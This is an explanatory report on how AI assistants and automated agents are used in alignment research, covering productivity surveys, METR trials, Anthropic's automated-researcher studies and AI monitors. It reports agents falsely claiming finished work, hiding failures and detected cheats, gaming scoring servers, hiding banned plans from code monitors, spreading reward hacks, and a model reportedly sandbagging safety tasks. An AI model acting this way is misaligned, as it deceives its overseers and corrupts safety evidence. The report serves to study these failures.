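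Four years later, the AI company Anthropic itself tried to limit this kind of help. At release, its Claude Fable 5 model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests related to building highly capable AI, such as designing the systems that train it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not tell users about the limit, and changed it after sharp criticism from developers and researchers. Alignment researchers often train models too, so a hidden limit could have weakened their experiments without their knowing why.

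### Heavy use, but little full delegation

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average and were 50% more productive because of it. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste for themselves. One said they gave throwaway research code straight to Claude but did conceptually difficult work themselves.

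The same study contains one of the few figures for alignment staff. Anthropic sorted each team's sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by their main task. Front-end work (building what users see on a screen) made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's sessions, the highest share of any team. This work often involved making charts of the team's data. Because the figure is a share of the team's own sessions, it doesn't show how much the team used Claude overall.

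Researchers in other fields have been slower to take up coding agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March of that year and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

AI safety researchers are probably well ahead of them, partly because their colleagues expect it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tells newcomers in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* that the most productive researchers in the field code with AI and that they should too. It offers no data for this, but advice from people already in the field may influence newcomers more than data would. Witschey and colleagues found that having seen others use security tools was the strongest predictor of using them.

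The reported gains grew quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question. The alignment researchers among the 130 could have gained much more or much less than the median.

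METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a broader survey from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three questions about value METR used.

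METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They knew about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and corrected their answers toward the truth.
- They knew about the finding and corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work from the other respondents.
- They are less able to switch to tasks where AI would help them most.

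METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. The last two would matter more for alignment, because METR's staff are the group in the survey most clearly doing safety work. If AI helps them less because of the work they do, other safety researchers may have the same problem, but the survey can't settle this.

METR's survey also has the usual weaknesses of relying on volunteers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, but the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

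### Why three times the speed isn't three times the value

People change what they do when some of it starts to take less time. METR (2026) illustrates the effect with an engineer who writes documents and changes code. Suppose a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five. If she splits an eight-hour day evenly between them, she finishes four documents and, on average, 0.8 of a code change. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour and she still splits her day evenly, she finishes four of each.

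Without AI, her new day's work would have taken 24 hours, so she could honestly say that AI makes her three times as fast. But she would never have chosen to make so many code changes at five hours each. The work she used to do in a day now takes 4.8 hours, which is a gain of 1.67 times. The gain in value lies somewhere between these figures and depends on how useful the extra code changes are. METR uses this formula:

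value = √(documents × code changes)

By this measure, her work has become 2.24 times as valuable. The median answers in METR's survey have a similar gap between speed and value.

METR staff use "Cadillac task" for a low-value task they do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026), who works there, gives examples such as diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. He points out that such work must have some value. If someone chooses to spend an hour using AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand, the result must be worth at least an hour of their normal coding.

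Alignment researchers may benefit more from quick extra checks than most people do. If a company will rely on an experiment to decide whether a model is safe, it could well be worth spending an hour to redo the statistics.

Extra tasks of this kind can make up a large part of what people do with AI. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work. The results suggested that the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The staff's own estimates were lower, and METR treats the model's figures as rough upper limits. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, about half the estimated work was on things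 that person wouldn't have done without AI.

Anthropic's poll of 130 people avoided some of this problem by asking about projects they would have worked on regardless. It still relied on people knowing how long those projects would have taken without AI.

### What happened when METR measured the time

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made software developers faster. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

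The slowdown was surprising, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. It applied to experts working on code they knew very well, with models much weaker than those of 2026. The gap between what the experts believed and what was measured is the more lasting lesson, because anyone who answers a survey about AI can make the same mistake.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

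| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the second set of results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

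The failed trial is quite strong evidence of adoption, though. These developers used AI so regularly that many wouldn't give it up for half of their tasks, even for money. It is weaker evidence that they were right to rely on AI, because the developers in the first trial had also thought it was helping them.

### Experiments and theory

AI assistants can be very useful to alignment researchers who run many small experiments. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a project on splitting the inner workings of a neural network into simpler parts. Its author spent most of the project training small "toy" models with different settings, studying the graphs, deciding what might be wrong, and trying again. More than 20 changes to the training method were possible, which made far too many combinations to test at once. The author thought a fleet of agents could run several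 rounds of this and give a person a short list of results to review, and that better tools might speed up the work by 3 to 5 times even if the AI models didn't improve.

Two months later the author cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The project had moved from toy models to real ones, so training runs took more than three hours instead of less than one. The measurements had also become harder to interpret, and the author spent more time deciding which experiments made sense. These were one person's forecasts, but within one project the expected gain fell by more than half as the experiments became more realistic.

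A researcher who replied to the essay agreed that people waste a ridiculous amount of time on mindless tasks, but didn't think those tasks were easy to automate. The researcher had already set up their experiments to give quick results, and expected to gain more from improving that setup than from handing work to agents.

Theorists have had less reason for enthusiasm. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, written when Claude 3 was new, describes its author's experience with AI. The author works in mathematical philosophy, which tries to turn loose ideas about minds and goals into exact definitions. When an AI wrote bad code, the author could keep pointing out problems until the code worked. But when they discussed alignment theory, the AI produced "garbage". It agreed with everything, repeated the author's points and rarely added a useful criticism. When it did try to reason, it was usually wrong.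 In 2022, people had asked for nearly the opposite, an AI that would act as a critical colleague.

The author wasn't sure why the two kinds of work differed so much, since both involve translating ordinary language into a formal one. AI companies may have had far more code than mathematical philosophy to train on. Another likely reason is that running a program can reveal its errors, while a person has to notice when a definition of "goal" fails to capture the idea.

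Since that account, models have proved famous theorems, so a theorist with a precise conjecture could now expect real help with it. AI seems to have improved less at finding the right definition. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research still found that models barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check.

### Work that looks finished

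Greenblatt's main complaint was about work he could check, at least with some effort. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes months of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the hardest parts, or the parts where a gap would be least obvious. On one small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts of the work without saying so in its report.

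He also saw outright cheating. On one task that involved improving a metric, he had several agents try different approaches and asked another model to combine the results. One approach scored much better than it should have because it was cheating. The model combining the results had detected this but reported it only when he asked, so he wasted time improving a mixture that included the cheat.

AI reviewers helped somewhat. Their reviews of simple work were often reasonable, but a confident write-up could persuade them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. They were also much more likely to miss cheating when they weren't told what kind to look for.

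Greenblatt is one user, and he says these problems are more common in his work because he runs agents for long periods without supervision on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see far fewer of them. But alignment researchers often have tasks more like his, with loose instructions and no simple test of success. He argues that this makes overselling worse for safety research than for capability research, though he thinks the difference is modest so far. The difference could grow if companies fix the failures that annoy paying customers and leave the ones that few people can detect.

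Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, supports part of his account. It describes some of the model's failures in employees' daily work. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After it had finished improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a chance result of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although its notes listed the typical time as about 7.58. An alignment researcher who compared two training methods this way could easily conclude that the one with more lucky runs was safer.

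In another case, an employee asked a simple question about how Anthropic's software handled messages. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. It ran a test only when the employee told it to, and the test showed that the second explanation was wrong too. Anthropic says several of its staff had been working on problems like these for months.

The company also followed up on employees' early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

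Some failures come from the product around a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, studied nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded in April that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. So researchers may have to reassess how far to trust an assistant after an update.

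Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problems he described would be much smaller within a year, on tasks equally hard for the models of the time. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where even human experts often disagree.

Even rare cheating adds up for someone who runs many agents. If agents cheated on 1% of tasks, a researcher who gave them 50 tasks would have about a 39% chance of at least one cheat.

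An agent can also mislead people without cheating. Greenblatt asked an agent to set up new development machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done. He discovered the problem when he started using the machines, and when he asked about it, the agent's reply showed that it had detected the failure. If an agent can't open one of five sets of test questions and doesn't report it, a researcher may report that a model passed all five.

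Researchers can reasonably distrust an assistant's account of its own work even when they have good reason to use the assistant. If a researcher can compare a coding agent's charts with the data, those charts are much more useful than the agent's statement that an experiment is complete.

### More to check, and fewer people in practice

Coding agents lack most of the barriers that kept developers from using older tools. A student could struggle with a fuzzer for 20 hours without success, but anyone can give an agent instructions in plain English, and the agent can set up many other tools itself. Researchers at the leading AI companies have access to these agents, and many now find it unpleasant to work without AI.

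Checking has become a bigger problem, partly because there is more to check. According to Kwa, ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, and that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

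A few checks take little effort. Greenblatt found that a model that had skipped part of a task without saying so would usually report this when asked whether it had followed all the instructions. Getting agents to finish their work without his asking was harder. He gave them a long checklist and had a second AI review the result, which mostly solved the problem with Opus 4.5 but made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to do more harm than good.

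Other checks need a researcher's judgment, which Anthropic employees considered the AI's weakest area. When the company asked 18 of them about Mythos Preview, only one thought it was ready to replace a junior researcher or engineer. The main weaknesses they reported included taste, verifying its own work, and judging what the evidence supported.

People may also lose some of the skill they need to check an AI's work. Several employees in Anthropic's 2025 interviews worried that they were getting less practice at writing code and finding bugs. One worried less about losing the skills themselves than about whether they could still supervise an AI safely without them. Another sometimes chose not to use Claude on a task it could easily have done, to keep in practice.

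## AI agents that run alignment experiments on their own

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that receives a goal and a way of scoring progress, then decides for itself which experiments to run. By contrast, many researchers now give AI assistants one task at a time. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 found that AARs could beat people's results on some alignment problems. Both studies used problems that had a way to score progress, which much of alignment research lacks.

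### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the people. It labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to outperform the weak one by drawing on what it already knows.

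In the main task, a model had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The researchers measured progress by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose that is 80%, and the teacher is right 60% of the time. A training method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

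Two of the study's researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, which would be 64.6% in this example. The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97, or 79.4%. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace without the correct labels. It sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and it could read the other agents' findings on a shared forum. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

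The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two researchers were adjusting old ones, and because they ran for far more hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second study, that would have cost $16,800. So the agents got a far better result for similar money.

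The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a math task and 0.47 on a coding task. The coding score was still double what people had achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the results by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one that Wen and colleagues describe had scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. They suspect that they failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model. Even so, the method did not pass a test that any method must pass before it can make a product safer.

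### Shortcuts nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer, so the teacher's labels no longer mattered. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program to check.

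Another trick used the scoring server. An agent changed its answer to one test question, left the others alone and checked whether its score went up, which revealed the right answer. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With a higher limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, despite working hard to make the tasks difficult to game. When the researchers blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The usual check for this problem is to use test questions that differ from the training questions, but some shortcuts worked on those too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

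Even so, the researchers say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them. That fits OpenAI's 2022 assumption that checking alignment research takes less work than doing it, but the researchers didn't publish any timings, and the agents worked on a problem whose results could be scored.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

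Anthropic's second study dealt more directly with the faults of real chatbots. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Then five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the other AARs' results, chose a training method and wrote a description of it. Once a monitoring AI had approved the code, the AAR trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the others and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

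The score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

They then took the geometric mean of the shares, so an agent couldn't win by ignoring a benchmark it found hard. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on all three, and one method raises it to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The method has closed 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the gaps, and ∛(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.4. Another method raises two benchmarks to 0.95 and leaves the third at 0.5, so its shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Its ordinary average is higher than the first method's, at 0.6 compared with 0.47, but its geometric mean is zero.

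The researchers kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior in conversation and another grades the result. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. So the agents depended on people who had selected varied benchmarks and read samples from each.

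The agents reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. On sycophancy, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap in the comparisons that Chen and colleagues report. All ten of the winning methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The authors later dropped "reliably" from the study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

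In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is much more encouraging than April's attempt with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of test that the researchers used to judge its work, and the test covered only the ten failures.

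### Twenty-eight researchers with one try each

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

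An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the computing needed to train the models.

The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could study each result and try again. The agents' score is also the highest of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a typical error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The paper adds that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

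Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents began by reading human research, so this result doesn't show that they can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

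### What helps a person trust the results

At 15 minutes each, reading and judging the 1,601 methods would take a person 400 hours. Rerunning them all would take even longer, so the researchers made the agents document each method clearly enough for a person to understand it. AI monitors approved the code and looked for cheating.

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, reasons and data. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't revise it to fit the result. The paper also gave people a readable explanation to check, which Coverity's customers often lacked when they dismissed a correct warning.

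One AI monitor read the agent's code to check whether it used benchmark questions or copied a stronger model, which the rules forbade. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. If the agent later edited its code, the code needed new approval. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark, so the researchers didn't have to trust the agents not to look.

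After each run, another monitor searched the full record of the agents' actions for cheating. It found 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, much as Mythos Preview had when it repeated the same measurement about 160 times. Other agents imitated the benchmarks' format in their training data, or tried to hide a banned plan from the monitor that approved their code. The later monitor found no cheating in the winning methods.

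Such monitors miss things, so the true rate may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can identify the cheating steps in long records of agents' research, including some on the weak-to-strong problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cheating steps found. The researchers had inserted most of the cheats themselves, and a monitor may notice that something is wrong without locating the exact step. Still, the result suggests Chen and colleagues were right to rely on hidden benchmarks as well as monitors.

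### Agents that copy each other's cheats

Both Anthropic teams let their agents read one another's code and results. In one comparison in the August study, agents with the forum closed 23% of the gap on sycophancy, while agents without it closed 17%. Sharing probably helps, but it may also spread bad habits.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code just to pass that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of its copies cheated if they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% if they saw only honest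 work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when the record showed that the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

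In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and no honest solution could pass every test, so the agents had an unusually strong incentive to cheat. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test Opus 4.8, the model behind the August study. Still, an alignment team that runs many agents together could reasonably delete cheats from the shared forum, since cheats marked as rejected may show other agents how to cheat.

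### Honest mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could lead people to trust a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Stopping agents from cheating wouldn't solve this problem.

Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on the difference between tasks that are only fuzzy and tasks that are also hard to supervise. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down an exact rule for it, but people judge the answer very well. On a hard-to-supervise task, people make systematic errors in judgment. They think one such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more powerful model.

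Another is combining many results into an overall safety assessment, such as an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Suppose ten studies test for a hidden objective, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study fail, that chance is at least 10%. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study were sound within its stated uncertainty.

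Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. In the August study, one model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. Agents can also make errors that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. As agents produce more research, people also have less time to review each piece.

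Scientists have often recovered from bad judgment. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to recover if a company acts on a mistaken safety assessment before they correct it.

Most of this is a prediction. Nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in comparable human research, though Bowkis and colleagues give examples of AI errors and suggest experiments that could help settle the question. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of papers, and reviewers would try to find them with AI help.

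Chen and colleagues reply that their problems are comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks to determine whether a method works. They originally wrote "objective benchmark" but dropped the word "objective" in the revised version. People had chosen the benchmarks and had to judge how much the results showed about a model's behavior in real use.

### The case for starting with a score

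Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan and the April study, thinks these difficulties are manageable. In *Alignment is not solved*, he concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he points out that researchers have found ways to measure several parts of the field, such as PGR and automated tests like Petri. Agents can work on those parts first. Where they lack good judgment about what to try, they can try many things, and people can have the most interesting results repeated.

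Leike still thinks people only need to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research. He expects them to be able to read and understand its work because it is in their own field.

A reader who replied to Leike doubted that anyone can separate the fuzzy parts of research and check only those. An agent that writes code for a simple experiment still decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it is impractical to double-check every such decision. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may also make the same poor choices, with no independent group to notice the mistakes.

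Joe Carlsmith makes a more detailed case for starting with measurable work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge number-go-up tasks by a score. In ordinary experimental science, they also have to interpret results and choose the next experiment, but they can test their interpretations and have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research, such as working out how an AI might deceive its developers or planning an overall strategy, often can't be tested, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith considers their record there rather weak.

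He hopes that companies will automate the experimental work first and use those experiments to get better at evaluating the rest. Thousands of agents could test different ways for AI to help people judge difficult arguments, or study the inner workings of models to learn when to trust them. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because, if agents found a method that worked in many areas, researchers could use it to train AI to judge fuzzier work.

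Bowkis and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that researchers can test such a method only where they already know the right answers. To rely on it elsewhere, researchers have to predict that it will work there too, and that prediction is hard to check. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is wrong, agents that excel at experiments may not be enough.

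Even if he is right, it is not obvious that people who care about safety should spend their time making agents better at experiments. Cotton-Barratt thinks they needn't, because AI companies are already building nearly the same abilities for capability research. He would rather prepare for a surplus of automated experiments by working out which numbers the agents should try to improve. For work on particular systems, such as Sonnet 5's training data for the early version of Opus 4.8, he suggests finding better ways to use AI labor.

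frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants AI companies to compete on safety research directly. The benchmark in the title doesn't exist yet. The author imagines a large collection of number-go-up safety tasks, such as finding the hidden flaw in a model that someone has deliberately altered. Scores on it would show researchers which tasks they could delegate, and to which models. They might also reveal a model that was surprisingly bad at safety work, or pretending to be.

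According to frmsaul, OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that the model sabotages safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI also wrote that it probably couldn't catch the model if it tried to do this covertly. A benchmark could expose a model that did badly on every safety task, but not one that did well on the benchmark and held back in real work.

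frmsaul and Cotton-Barratt disagree less than it seems. Somebody would have to decide what the benchmark measured, and that is the kind of work Cotton-Barratt wants more of.

### Where agents still needed people

Agents might eventually design the benchmarks as well. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked a research agent built on the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model to create tests for other research agents. It could do the whole job, but without guidance it produced a test that was too easy to be useful. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it.

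Another test was about whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 when a person specified the test's subject in one sentence, and 66 when a person wrote a detailed plan and selected the source material. On a third test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed plan lowered the score only from 91 to 84. Each test had only ten tasks, and the authors favor keeping people involved in AI research. But their result supports the division of labor that Chen and colleagues suggest, and it shows that people had to work out much of the test themselves rather than just choose a topic.

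Agents did worse when they had to answer an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper, with authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

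The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but rejected them after small, weak experiments and never returned to them. One agent tried a few signals for detecting when a model's data had changed and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of these flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

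This was the same Claude model that had beaten the ideas of 28 researchers in the August study. An agent whose work is scored can recover from a bad idea, because the next score shows whether it has improved. The agents in Kirgis's study received plenty of criticism, but they had to decide for themselves what it meant for their plans, and they did that badly. They didn't cheat, and they reported their negative results honestly, so anyone relying on their papers would have had to spot the poor reasoning.

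Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, so agents may already do better.

### Who uses these agents regularly

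Adoption would mean that alignment teams run AARs routinely and act on what they find. There is little public evidence of this so far. In both of Anthropic's studies, the people who built the agents also ran them and judged the results. Neither study reports that Anthropic used an agent's method to train a released model.

Leike writes that at Anthropic, Claude now writes almost all the research code, runs many standard experiments mostly by itself, and does most of the reading of AI conversations. He adds that the company uses automated tests for bad behavior to guide its alignment training. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That suggests they valued the tools highly, but the question was about assistants and coding tools, and the choice was hypothetical.

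According to frmsaul, AI companies are also building or buying safety research tasks and internally testing how well their models do on them. At least two small companies specialize in supplying such tasks. So AI companies seem to be preparing to use these agents more widely, even if few alignment researchers rely on them yet.

Anthropic has published the code for both studies, so other researchers can try the agents without building their own. To use them regularly, researchers would need money for computing and a problem on which results can be scored reliably. A method would reach real products only if the people who train them accepted it. Wen and colleagues note that a production team also cares whether a method runs efficiently on its hardware and works with its existing systems, neither of which counted toward the agents' score.

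## AI monitors and auditors: false alarms and excessive trust

AI agents now produce more work than people can read. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, and a typical engineer there was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to check all that code. Companies therefore use other AI systems to check what AI does and alert a person when something looks wrong.

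A company can switch on an AI monitor for everyone at once, so getting it into regular use is easier than it was with fuzzers or formal methods. Getting people to respond well to its alerts is harder. Serious misconduct is probably very rare compared with ordinary work, so most alarms about it may be false.

### Audits, code review and monitors

Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, automates audits of AI models. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as an assistant discovering that it has made a serious mistake. One AI, the auditor, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the model tries to use, so the model can appear to send emails or delete files without doing any damage. A second AI scores each conversation for deception, flattery and other faults, and the researcher can read the worst ones.

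Anthropic runs Petri on its new models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, along with fixed sets of tests and monitoring models in training and use. But an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no problems. When researchers have trained a hidden behavior into a model and had AI auditors look for it, the auditors' success has depended heavily on the training method.

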